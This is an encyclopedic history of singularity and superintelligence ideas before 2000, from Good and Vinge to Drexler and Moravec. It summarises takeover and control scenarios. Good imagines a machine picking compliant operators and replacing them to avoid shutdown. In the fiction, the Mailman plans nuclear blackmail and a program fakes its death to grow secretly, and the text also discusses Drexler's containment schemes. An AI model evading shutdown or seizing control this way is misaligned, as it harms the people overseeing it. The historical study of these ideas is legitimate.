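# The technological singularity and superintelligence in fiction and essays before 2000

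## Ideas about runaway machine intelligence before 1980

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and the future becomes much harder to understand. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the term this meaning in the 1980s. Over the next two decades, a small group of novelists, engineers and mailing-list writers argued about how soon this point might come, how fast events would then move, and what would happen to people. Much of the argument concerned superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. As a rough measure, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggests in *The Singularity* that a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

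Later writers on the singularity inherited a few ideas from before 1980. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes two predecessors. It takes a sentence containing the word "singularity" from a 1958 memoir of the mathematician John von Neumann, and a paragraph describing a mechanism for runaway machine intelligence from a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

### Ulam's sentence about von Neumann

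Von Neumann worked on quantum theory, game theory and the first electronic computers, and died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

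The sentence is weak evidence that von Neumann had a worked-out theory. It is Ulam's own summary, and he did not date the conversation or say which of the two men chose the word. When Ulam (1957) sent a first draft to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, he explained that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline.

Von Neumann's published work gives a better idea of what he may have meant. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he argued that the industrial revolution had stayed tolerably safe because each increase in power could spread over more territory, but that by the 1950s technology's effects spanned the Earth and had no room left to spread. He expected nuclear energy, automation and control of the climate to deepen the crisis before 1980, and wrote that "nobody can say" when or how it would end. He thought bans would fail because useful and harmful techniques lie too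 close together to separate. The crisis he described does not depend on machines becoming cleverer than people. Vinge also read Ulam's sentence as a remark about ordinary progress.

In his lectures on automata, von Neumann came close to the idea of runaway machine intelligence. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline posted on the web forum LessWrong, quotes a 1949 lecture on machines that build other machines. Von Neumann said that a machine below a critical size can build only machines simpler than itself, but that above this size the process can become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and capable than itself. His subject was complexity and reproduction, and he did not apply the idea to intelligence.

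### What "singularity" means in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or stops behaving smoothly. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, because division by zero is undefined. This singularity is fairly simple, since the size of 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero from either side.

In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a much wilder case. The standard example is the function e^(1/z), where z is a complex number. As z approaches zero, the function grows to infinity if z is positive, shrinks to zero if z is negative, and circles forever without settling if z is on the imaginary axis. In any region around zero, however small, the function takes every complex value except zero infinitely often. Knowing that z is close to zero therefore barely narrows down the function's value.

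As mathematicians, Ulam and von Neumann would have known this distinction, which suits an unpredictable future better than a quantity that becomes infinite. On the next page of the memoir, Ulam joked that von Neumann forecast political events by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where its values are known, but it cannot assign a value at an essential singularity. Ulam did not connect the two remarks, so the fit may be accidental.

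In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a singularity is a breakdown of spacetime. The most widely accepted criterion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), is a path through spacetime that ends after a finite length and cannot be extended. The curvature of spacetime may grow without bound along the path, as it does inside the simplest model of a black hole. Many physicists take such a prediction as a sign that the theory has stopped working. Vinge uses the word in a similar way, for a point at which "our models must be discarded".

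Writers on technology have since used the term in several ways, which Chalmers ranks from loosest to strictest. In the loosest sense, it means any technological change so rapid that its consequences become unpredictable, which covers Ulam's sentence. In the strictest sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity within a finite time, an idea later writers expressed in equations. Chalmers uses the word only for a runaway process in which machines design better machines. Vinge's sense requires only the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence.

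### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might overtake people is older than the computer. The English novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would hold "the real supremacy over the world", though only "in the course of ages". The British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing expected this sooner. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his 1951 warning that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" In another talk that year, which lukeprog quotes, Turing said he expected machines to outstrip human powers soon after they began to think, and to take control at some stage.

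Good had worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park during the war, and the two had talked there about intelligent machines. He gave the first version of his own argument in a lecture at IBM on the perceptron, an early machine that learned to recognise shapes through a network of artificial neurons. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once somebody has built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, it can start designing a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would then occur and that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

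The version that later writers quote comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine far better than any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
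4. Those machines would be better designers again, and the same step repeats.
5. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to fault because they follow mostly from the definition. A machine that was brilliant at everything except engineering would not count as ultraintelligent. But the definition assumes that a machine's intelligence can be compared with a person's, and Chalmers notes that a critic might deny this.

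Steps 4 and 5 need more support than Good gave them. If each machine designs a better successor, but each improvement is half the size of the one before, the machines improve forever and the total gain never exceeds twice the first improvement. An explosion requires the designers' skill to grow faster than the difficulty of the design problem, and Good did not show that it would. He also did not establish how long each round would take. If a machine needed thirty years to design its successor, the explosion would be slow.

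The argument also does not address whether anyone can build the first ultraintelligent machine. Good defended that separately, with an argument about cost. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, quotes Good's reply that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but that if one were possible, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent. In 1962 Good had made the same point with animals, saying that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that getting from there to a baby, and then to a baby Newton, was mostly a matter of spending more. Good had no data to support this guess about where the difficulty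 lies.

### The docile machine

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many quotations leave out. The wording implies that its makers would not know how to control it and would have to ask it. In his 1959 lecture, Good had already written that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

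He also thought that no mechanical brain would be much use until it neared a critical size, so the world would pass quickly, with very little warning, from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt.

By 1970 Good had considered the obvious safeguard of switching off the power. But in a passage that lukeprog reproduces, he wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He therefore wanted people to watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians, and called for an association to study the question.

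Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Barrat connects this hope with the Cold War and with Good's wartime experience of computers. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

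His dates moved too. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early forecasts about AI, collected them:

- In 1959 Good gave 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, for a really useful artificial brain. That means roughly 1972 to 1989, on the condition that it came within a century at all, which he thought more likely than not.
- In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the explosion itself, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.
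- In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century.
- In 1970 he put it at about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

Good's optimism was not unusual for his time. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, partly because earlier promises had failed. Good's paper had few academic readers even before then.

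### Moore's law

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a short magazine article about integrated circuits, which are slices of silicon carrying many electronic components. Packing more components onto a chip makes each one cheaper, until so many chips come out faulty that the saving disappears. Moore tracked the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. In a passage reprinted in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, he wrote that this number had been rising by "roughly a factor of two per year". He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years.

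In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, Moore (1965) expected as many as 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. Doubling every year for ten years multiplies a quantity by 1,024, so his forecast implies a starting figure of about 64. He expected home computers and portable communications equipment to result. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore, by then at Intel, slowed the forecast in 1975 to a doubling every two years, after adding newer data that included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. At the slower rate, the number of components grows 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty.

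Moore's law is an observation about manufacturing and cost. It concerns the number of components and does not directly measure how fast a computer runs or how well it thinks. Later writers used the term loosely for the doubling of computing power, which von Neumann had already noted in the 1950s, when he remarked that the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945. If the doubling is steady, anyone with an estimate of the brain's computing power can calculate when machines will match it. That date applies only to hardware, since nobody had a similar curve for programs.

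### Distant giants and obedient robots

Fiction had imagined superhuman minds well before Good wrote, usually in the distant future. *Last and First Men* (1930), by the British writer Olaf Stapledon, follows eighteen human species over two billion years. One of these species, tens of millions of years from now, breeds brains so large that they are housed in buildings. These Great Brains reach the limits of their understanding and design a superior species to succeed them. This resembles Good's argument, but Stapledon's change happens too slowly to affect any reader. His *Star Maker* (1937) imagines even greater minds, made of whole worlds and galaxies. Vinge later recalled that science-fiction writers could once place such fantasies "millions of years in the future".

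Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* describes the opening of Fredric Brown's one-page story "Answer" (1954), in which a character solders the last connection between all the giant computers in the universe. The first question put to the new machine is whether there is a God, and it replies that there is now. The story ends almost immediately afterward, without showing how people live with the consequences.

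From 1942, the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories were made safe by three laws built into their brains. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. Most of the plots come from conflicts between the laws, which an engineer usually resolves. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the laws lead the computers that manage the world economy to begin steering humanity for its own good. Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) takes a darker view of the same idea. Its machines exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and they interfere with every part of life until people have nothing left to do.

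A few novels set the danger close to their own time. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the American and Soviet defence computers end the arms race by taking over. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a program spreads through computer networks, improves its own intelligence and fakes its death to grow in secret. Both novels pit people against a machine, and the people themselves change little. Daniel Keyes's earlier story "Flowers for Algernon" (1959) describes rising intelligence from the inside, through the diary of a man who becomes much more intelligent after an operation. His gains fade within months, and society does not change.

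The literature still lacked a reasoned prediction of a near date for runaway machine intelligence. Good offered dates, but he based them on judgement and pushed them back as the years passed. Moore had a measured trend, but he applied it to the price of electronics, not to machine intelligence. No well-known story had shown characters living through the kind of runaway Good described, with their own minds growing along with the machines and the world they knew due to end within their lifetimes.

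## Vernor Vinge's first stories and essay on the singularity, 1981 to 1986

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote most of his fiction in the holidays. He came to the idea of the singularity when he found he could not write a story about intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability through computers, networks or biology rather than building a separate artificial mind.

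### "Bookworm, Run!" and its missing sequel

Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, in his last year of high school, and *Analog* magazine published it in 1966. The hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee. According to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!*, surgery has given him human-level intelligence, and an experiment has added a wireless link to his brain. Cyborgs were already common in science fiction, but Hugo Book Club Blog's *A tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024) points out that earlier writers had used the machinery to strengthen a character's body or unsettle his sense of identity. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge listed one earlier story beside his own, Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962).

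A chimpanzee suits this plot because amplification brings him up to about the reader's level. The natural sequel would follow the first amplified human, but Vinge recalled when he reprinted the story in a 1987 collection that he had never written it. He had once tried something similar, and Analog's editor, John W. Campbell, began his rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

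Superintelligent characters are hard to write because their thoughts have to come from the author. A writer can fake speed by spending a week on a reply that the character gives in a second, but cannot supply an idea that is beyond the writer. In Vinge's comparison, a bright man like Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a dog never could. Campbell's verdict was too sweeping for modest cases such as Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon", whose diarist becomes a genius but stays within the human range.

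### The network in True Names

Vinge's first attempt to get around the problem was the novella *True Names* (Vinge, 1981), which he wrote in 1979 and 1980. When it appeared, the internet had a couple of hundred computers, according to the University of Houston's *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future*.

Roger Pollack writes interactive novels in the woods of northern California. As "Mr. Slippery" he also belongs to the Coven, a club of hackers who meet inside the world's computer network and call themselves warlocks. They hide their real names even from one another, because anyone who learns a warlock's true name can blackmail him. Government agents have learned Pollack's and force him to spy on another member, the Mailman, who has been secretly altering the programs that allocate federal resources and interpret federal law. Investigators can check the programs against paper copies only in the older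 departments, where about 30% show tampering.

Pollack enters the network through five electrodes on his scalp. He perceives a landscape called the Other Plane, in which ponds stand for databases, a mountain ledge for a satellite, and a castle with a moat of lava for the Coven's meeting place. Vinge gives the link a capacity of about fifty thousand baud, much less than a video channel. That is enough because the electrodes supply only cues, and Pollack's imagination adds details such as cold air and wet boots, much as a reader builds a scene from a few dozen words.

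Some of the warlocks defend the magic as practical, because they find spells and castles easier to think with than files and communications protocols. Pollack believes that governments have fallen behind the hackers because officials refuse to indulge in fantasy. He also suspects that the warlocks use magic simply because such a world is fun. The historian Janet Abbate writes in *True Risks?* that the novella inspired a generation of computer scientists to think about life online in new ways.

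### The Mailman

The Mailman communicates only through a printing terminal in the castle, and his replies take between an hour and a week. A signal can reach any point on Earth in a fraction of a second, so Erythrina, one of the most powerful warlocks, infers from the delay that he is at least half an hour away at the speed of light, probably in the asteroid belt. She suspects he is an alien agent taking over human civilisation through its computers.

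Near the end of the story, Erythrina finds that the delay has a different cause. About ten years earlier, a team at the US National Security Agency had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a small program, or kernel, that would run inside large systems and gradually grow in power and awareness, whatever mistakes the operators made. Managers cancelled the project, but Erythrina guesses that somebody carelessly left a copy behind. The program needs hours of computing to produce seconds of conscious thought, and leaves anything urgent to simpler programs. After several years, it has been conscious for only fifteen or twenty hours, which is less than a thousandth of the time if "several" means three.

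The Mailman grows over years, much more slowly than in Good's intelligence explosion, and does not design its own successors. It grows partly because people keep enlarging the networks around it. It never rebels against its purpose. Erythrina says that "he was only doing what he had been designed to do", which was to protect the system from everyone, including its owners. She thinks it would eventually have used nuclear blackmail to control the rest of the world. The Mailman is dangerous because it carries out its instructions too thoroughly, like Williamson's robots in "With Folded Hands".

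### Two people become gods for a few minutes

To find the Mailman, Pollack and Erythrina persuade the government to open its systems to them. They also take over several hundred other users' processors, and in three minutes they search five years of transmissions from space probes. They then seize computing power across North America. The incoming data, equivalent to hearing ten million telephone calls at once, nearly destroys Pollack's mind. He recovers by spreading his thinking across the computers, so that they filter the data before it reaches him, as parts of the brain filter what the senses take in. Vinge describes Pollack's former self as "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become".

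Vinge depicts this state mostly as greater speed and wider perception, which a reader can imagine by scaling up ordinary experience. Pollack senses every aircraft and bank payment, and he needs only a little of his attention to misdirect the soldiers hunting for his body. He still talks with Erythrina in plain English, and his fears and loyalties remain recognisable.

Vinge also keeps the episode short. Late in the fight, one character refers to "the last thousand seconds", or about 17 minutes. Afterwards Pollack remembers his larger self only as a fuzzy dream, and feels like a fish trying to imagine what a man in an aeroplane feels. Another warlock, who has only seen the wreckage, says the fighters are as far above him as he is above a chimpanzee. Vinge comes close to the story that Campbell thought impossible, by telling much of it from the viewpoint of lesser minds and returning his heroes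 to ordinary human intelligence.

The fight with DON.MAC, the Mailman's automatic defender program, consumes almost all the connected computing power in the world. Nearly a billion people face blank screens, missiles explode in their silos, and a depression follows. Once they have won, Pollack and Erythrina could rule the Earth. She runs a simulation and finds that they would have to destroy at least four to six major cities and build a secret police force, and they give up their power.

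Ten weeks later, signs of something like the Mailman reappear. Pollack fears Erythrina has betrayed him and travels to her home in Providence, Rhode Island, with a pistol. He finds Debby Charteris, a frail old woman who once programmed missile defences and has since had a stroke. On the network, her software detects when her attention fails and reloads the last thirty seconds of her short-term memory. She has also adapted the Mailman's kernel to accept a human personality, and is gradually moving her own into it. When her body dies, she will survive as an upload, a person's mind copied from the brain and run as software. She will think as slowly as the Mailman did until she can design faster processors.

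Charteris tells Pollack that he could probably still stop her, and he chooses not to. He reflects that every species must pass through a few years or decades when its future "rests on the goodwill of one or two persons", and is thankful that the person is her. He has known her for over a year, but he cannot check what she will want once she is software. After that period, he expects faster machines to give everyone the powers that now take a planet's resources. He can barely imagine what would follow. Vinge did not yet call such a change a singularity.

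### Minsky's afterword

Marvin Minsky wrote an afterword for the 1984 edition, and a variant of it for his own theory of the mind. Minsky (1984) was interested in Vinge's castles and spells as an account of how people use things they do not understand. He argued that an icon represents how somebody can use a program and need not resemble how the program works. He thought the conscious mind handles the rest of the brain in the same way. For example, a person who decides to turn left while walking gives a simple command without knowing anything about the hundreds of muscles and joints involved.

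He expected programming to move in the same direction. Its days "as we know it" were numbered, he wrote, because people would eventually describe what they wanted, and large "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He saw three dangers in this:

- People may not know what they want. They tend to assume that they have clear wishes and merely express them badly, but their wishes often conflict.
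- A servant with a free choice of methods may carry out an order in a way its owner never intended, as in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice.
- People will be tempted to build programs that improve themselves, partly to avoid the effort of working out their own desires. With machines that powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their own goals ahead of people's.

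The third danger combines self-improvement with Good's worry about control, and Minsky attributed it to ordinary carelessness. His example, the Mailman, fits the second danger at least as well. Minsky wrote that the Mailman has motives of its own, but in Vinge's plot it pursues the goal its programmers gave it.

Minsky wrote that most of the knowledge needed to make such machines intelligent was still missing, and he gave no date for acquiring it. He thought hardware was less of an obstacle. A million bits of computer memory had cost a million dollars in 1960, he wrote, and cost a hundred dollars by 1984, which means the price halved about every 22 months. He also asked whether the software Erythrina would be a genuine extension of the woman or a new being that merely resembled her. He gave only a partial answer, which was that life inside a machine could be very much like ordinary life because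 human minds are already processes running in a machine.

### The 1983 column in Omni

Vinge said in a 2003 interview with the journalist Jayme Lynn Blaschke that he first used "singularity" in his own sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He then wrote a piece of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of Omni, a magazine of science and science fiction. On his web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

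The central passage, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reprints, begins with the prediction that "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." Vinge wrote that history would then reach "a kind of singularity". He compared it to the "knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole, and expected that people could not understand the world that followed. In a 2001 interview, which the dictionary also quotes, he explained more clearly that after a human-equivalent intelligence arrives, the creative impetus no longer comes from people, so its results are in some sense unknowable to them.

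The comparison with a black hole is loose. An outside observer cannot see the centre because it lies behind the event horizon, the boundary beyond which light cannot escape. According to general relativity, a traveller could cross the horizon of a large enough black hole without noticing. If the analogy holds, a future can be impossible to foresee from a distance without seeming abrupt to the people who live through it.

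Vinge believed that the singularity already troubled a number of science-fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. In his view, a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, so that its world would still be intelligible. His novel *The Peace War* (1984) uses a similar device. War and plague have reduced the population, and a world government suppresses advanced technology.

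The column extends Campbell's rule for authors to history, arguing that if nobody can write from inside a superhuman mind, nobody can foresee a world that such minds run. This inference is reasonable but may go too far, since people can often predict some things about those who are cleverer than they are. The writers' difficulty is much weaker evidence that superhuman minds will arrive "soon", because it would be just as great if they were a thousand years away. The central passage offers no separate argument about timing.

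### Why the near future became hard to write

In interviews Vinge described two problems, one of which was the pace of ordinary technology. He said in Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet* (1999) that in the early 1960s a writer could easily have ideas that did not come true for 20 or 30 years. By the 1990s this was much harder, partly because engineers had picked up science fiction's habit of inventing scenarios. He liked to tell of a friend who found *True Names* "too far out" when it was new and "really too conventional" when she reread it four years later.

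Vinge's other problem, which would remain even if engineers slowed down, was that two kinds of fiction he liked now conflicted. He told Blaschke that he enjoyed both technically careful fiction and the vast histories of Stapledon, but that empires among the planets or stars now seemed likely to belong to posthumans, beings descended from or made by humans whose abilities lie far outside the human range. "That's sad," he said, since neither he nor his audience was posthuman. He noticed other authors quietly arranging their plots so that superhuman minds had not arrived, stayed out of the story, or were somehow held back. He later solved the problem in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) by inventing a galaxy whose regions limit how far intelligence can develop.

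Vinge thought that most people who considered technical progress in the late twentieth century came upon the problem independently, and he seems to have done so himself. He told Blaschke that he had "discovered" Good's 1965 paper, which suggests that he had not started from it, though he did not say when he read it.

### Marooned in Realtime

In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge avoided depicting the singularity by having his characters miss it. They own machines that produce "bobbles", mirrored spheres inside which time stops until a chosen date. A person in a bobble feels no time pass and can travel any distance into the future, but can't go back. Some people enter bobbles deliberately, while others are trapped in them by accident or crime.

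Sometime in the twenty-third century, everyone outside the bobbles disappears. The travellers who emerge later find ruins and no people. About fifty million years on, Yelén and Marta Korolev are gathering the survivors, roughly 300 people, into one settlement that might restart civilisation. The group travels forward together, and during one jump somebody sabotages the controls so that Marta is left outside in "realtime", the travellers' word for ordinary time. She lives out her life alone on the empty Earth and dies before the others return. Wil Brierson, a detective from the twenty-first century, has to find out who sabotaged the controls.

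The murder gives Vinge a human-scale plot with a culprit and a solution, while the larger disappearance stays in the background. He can still show what led up to it because the travellers left at different dates. Those who left last own far more advanced machines, which Brierson's contemporaries can't build or fully understand, so the settlement contains a rough record of accelerating progress up to the last departures.

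The characters argue over several explanations for the disappearance. One is that people destroyed themselves through war or disease. Another is an alien invasion. The historian Juan Chanson is the main proponent of this explanation, and he fears that the invaders may come back. The engineer Tunç Blumenthal, who left later than almost anyone, favours the singularity. He thinks humanity advanced to a higher stage of existence while the travellers were away. He remembers people linking their minds ever more closely with computers, and progress that kept speeding up.

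Blumenthal's testimony is the best available because he saw the most, but he did not see the end either. His theory explains the acceleration but not why nobody stayed behind or left a message. The travellers would find an empty planet whether humanity had become something greater or had died. Vinge never confirms any of the explanations. He later compared this ignorance to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers find no sign of alien civilisations. In the Blaschke interview he called the two mysteries almost "the dual of each other", one about nearby time and the other about distant space.

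*Marooned in Realtime* brought the idea to people beyond *Omni*'s readers. Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, wrote in his introduction to Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) that the idea had "haunted" him since he read the novel. By then its meaning had begun to shift. In April 1989 *Analog* published Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", in which a character credits the singularity to Vinge. In the passage quoted by the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, the character defines it as a time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people, and does not mention the greater-than-human minds that Vinge considered essential.

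## Drexler, Moravec and Kurzweil on machines that outgrow people, 1986 to 1999

In his early fiction and his *Omni* column, Vinge left open how anyone would build superhuman machines and when computers would be fast enough. Three non-fiction writers worked on these questions. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described a way to build things almost atom by atom, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing a human brain does, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technical progress keeps speeding up. Vinge cited Drexler and Moravec in his 1993 essay.

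### Drexler's assembler

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler began with the machinery inside living cells. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins small molecules in the order they specify. Drexler expected engineers to design proteins that do similar work, and then use them to build tougher machines from metal, ceramic or diamond. This would lead to the assembler, a programmable, molecule-sized machine that adds a few atoms at a time to an object, in almost any stable pattern. Assemblers could build nearly anything people can design, including more assemblers. Drexler thought they would "sweep the world within ten to fifty years", or between 1996 and 2036.

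Drexler's main evidence was that cells already contain working molecular machines. Some cells copy DNA with less than one error in 100 billion operations, despite constant jostling from heat, because they proofread the copy. This shows that molecular machines are possible, but it is weaker support for diamond machines unlike anything in a cell. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, lists the chemist Richard Smalley, the physicist Richard Jones and the Royal Society among Drexler's later critics. Drexler told the organisation that they had misunderstood him, and that his concept does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object. In 1986 he had written, under the heading "Universal Assemblers", that assemblers would build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist".

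Assemblers would also make much smaller and faster computers. Drexler calculated that even a mechanical computer with parts a few atoms wide would be faster than the electronic computers of the 1980s. Its signals would move 100,000 times more slowly but travel only a millionth as far, so they would arrive in a tenth of the time. He expected electronic versions to be thousands of times faster than existing microcomputers.

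### Automated engineering and its limits

Drexler expected programs running on such hardware to take over engineering design. They would not need to resemble a person. In one scheme he discussed, thousands of simple programs trade services in a market, some proposing changes to a design and others analysing them. He suggested that automated engineers might work a million times faster than human ones, so an organisation that used them for a year would gain "a million years' worth of engineering advance".

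Unlike Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, Drexler's requires only that machines think faster than people. But it assumes that engineers are limited by how fast they think. They also have to test their designs, and faster thinking doesn't shorten a ten-year trial of a medical implant. Drexler's tiny devices would be quick to build and test, so his figure is most plausible for them.

Drexler worried most about replicators, assemblers that copy themselves and might spread uncontrollably. He thought a dangerous replicator would be much simpler to design than a defence against it, as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The first group to build assemblers would therefore have to contain them while it developed defences. He proposed handing out assemblers that make only a fixed list of products, and letting people experiment in sealed laboratories the size of a thumb. Each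 laboratory would have a workspace no wider than a hair, inside layers of sensors and diamond, and trying to open it would set off a charge that destroys the contents. People could send designs out as information, and the limited assemblers could build them after a public safety review.

Drexler proposed controlling AI with the methods that societies use to control powerful institutions. Many systems, designed by different people, would propose ideas, criticise them and check one another. He concluded that AI systems could be made "trustworthy, at least by human standards".

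The sealed laboratory is a strong safeguard against the simple, unintelligent replicators Drexler had in mind. It is weaker against a clever designer, because people must still decide whether a design they may not understand is safe to release. Having systems check each other helps only if they do not make the same mistakes or cooperate against their owners. Vinge rejected the idea that anyone could confine superhuman minds. Drexler's plan also gives one group enormous power, since he expected the leader in an uncertain arms race to use its advantage to stop rivals from catching up.

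### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, discussed Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in *Book Review* (1986), written for the magazine *Technology Review*. His own interest in computing power came from trying to make robots see. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that by the early 1970s it was obvious to him that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs.

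In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec compared the brain with a computer by starting from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, gave the details of the comparison, and Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, restated the cost trend. Together, the steps are:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each reports edges or movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, so it makes ten million detections per second.
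2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion operations per second, about the speed of a Cray 2 supercomputer.
3. If the rest of the brain works as efficiently and does 10,000 times as much, the whole brain needs 10 trillion operations per second.
4. Computers had improved a thousandfold every 20 years, which is one doubling every two years. A $10,000 workstation of the mid-1980s did about a million operations per second. It had to become ten million times faster, which takes about 23 doublings, or 46 years.

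This gives a date of about 2031. Moravec himself expected a $10,000 computer with the power of a brain by about 2020 or 2030.

The third step is the weakest. Moravec said he scaled up from the retina to the brain by counting neurons. The retina has about 100 million neurons, so a ratio of 10,000 implies a trillion neurons in the brain, at the top of the range scientists then gave. With the 100 billion he used in 1998, his estimate of the brain's computing power falls to one trillion operations per second.

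In *Robot* (1999) he scaled by volume instead, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he now needed 100 trillion operations per second. The requirement had risen tenfold with each new method, as his own account shows:

| When Moravec made the estimate | Method | Operations per second | When he expected the hardware |
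|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Counting switching operations in the brain | 1 trillion | In about 10 years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10 trillion | By about 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1999 | Retina, scaled by volume | 100 trillion | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

The last date hardly changed because computers were improving faster. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) plotted 150 machines built since 1900. He found that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s.

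The forecast depends heavily on this doubling rate. AI researchers' computers did about 500 million operations per second in 1998, so they needed between 17 and 18 more doublings to reach Moravec's target. At one doubling a year, they would reach it in about 2016, at one every 18 months in about 2024, and at one every two years in about 2033. A tenfold error in the brain estimate would shift the date by only three to seven years.

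Moravec used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 3 trillion operations per second to do this, which is one-thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He argued that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, so the match supported his estimate. This is a poor test, because he had no independent measure of that efficiency, and one-three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

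### From fast computers to thinking machines

Moravec expected the programs for such hardware to come from robotics, where researchers would repeat the evolution of animal minds. In 1991 he predicted that general-purpose robots would reach a reptile's brainpower between 2000 and 2010 and learn like small mammals by 2020. By 2030 they would plan by simulating the world, as monkeys might, and by 2040 they would reason like people.

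Moravec put reasoning last in his forecast of robot development because perception and movement had proved much harder to automate. Those abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people do it badly. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computing power is slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century.

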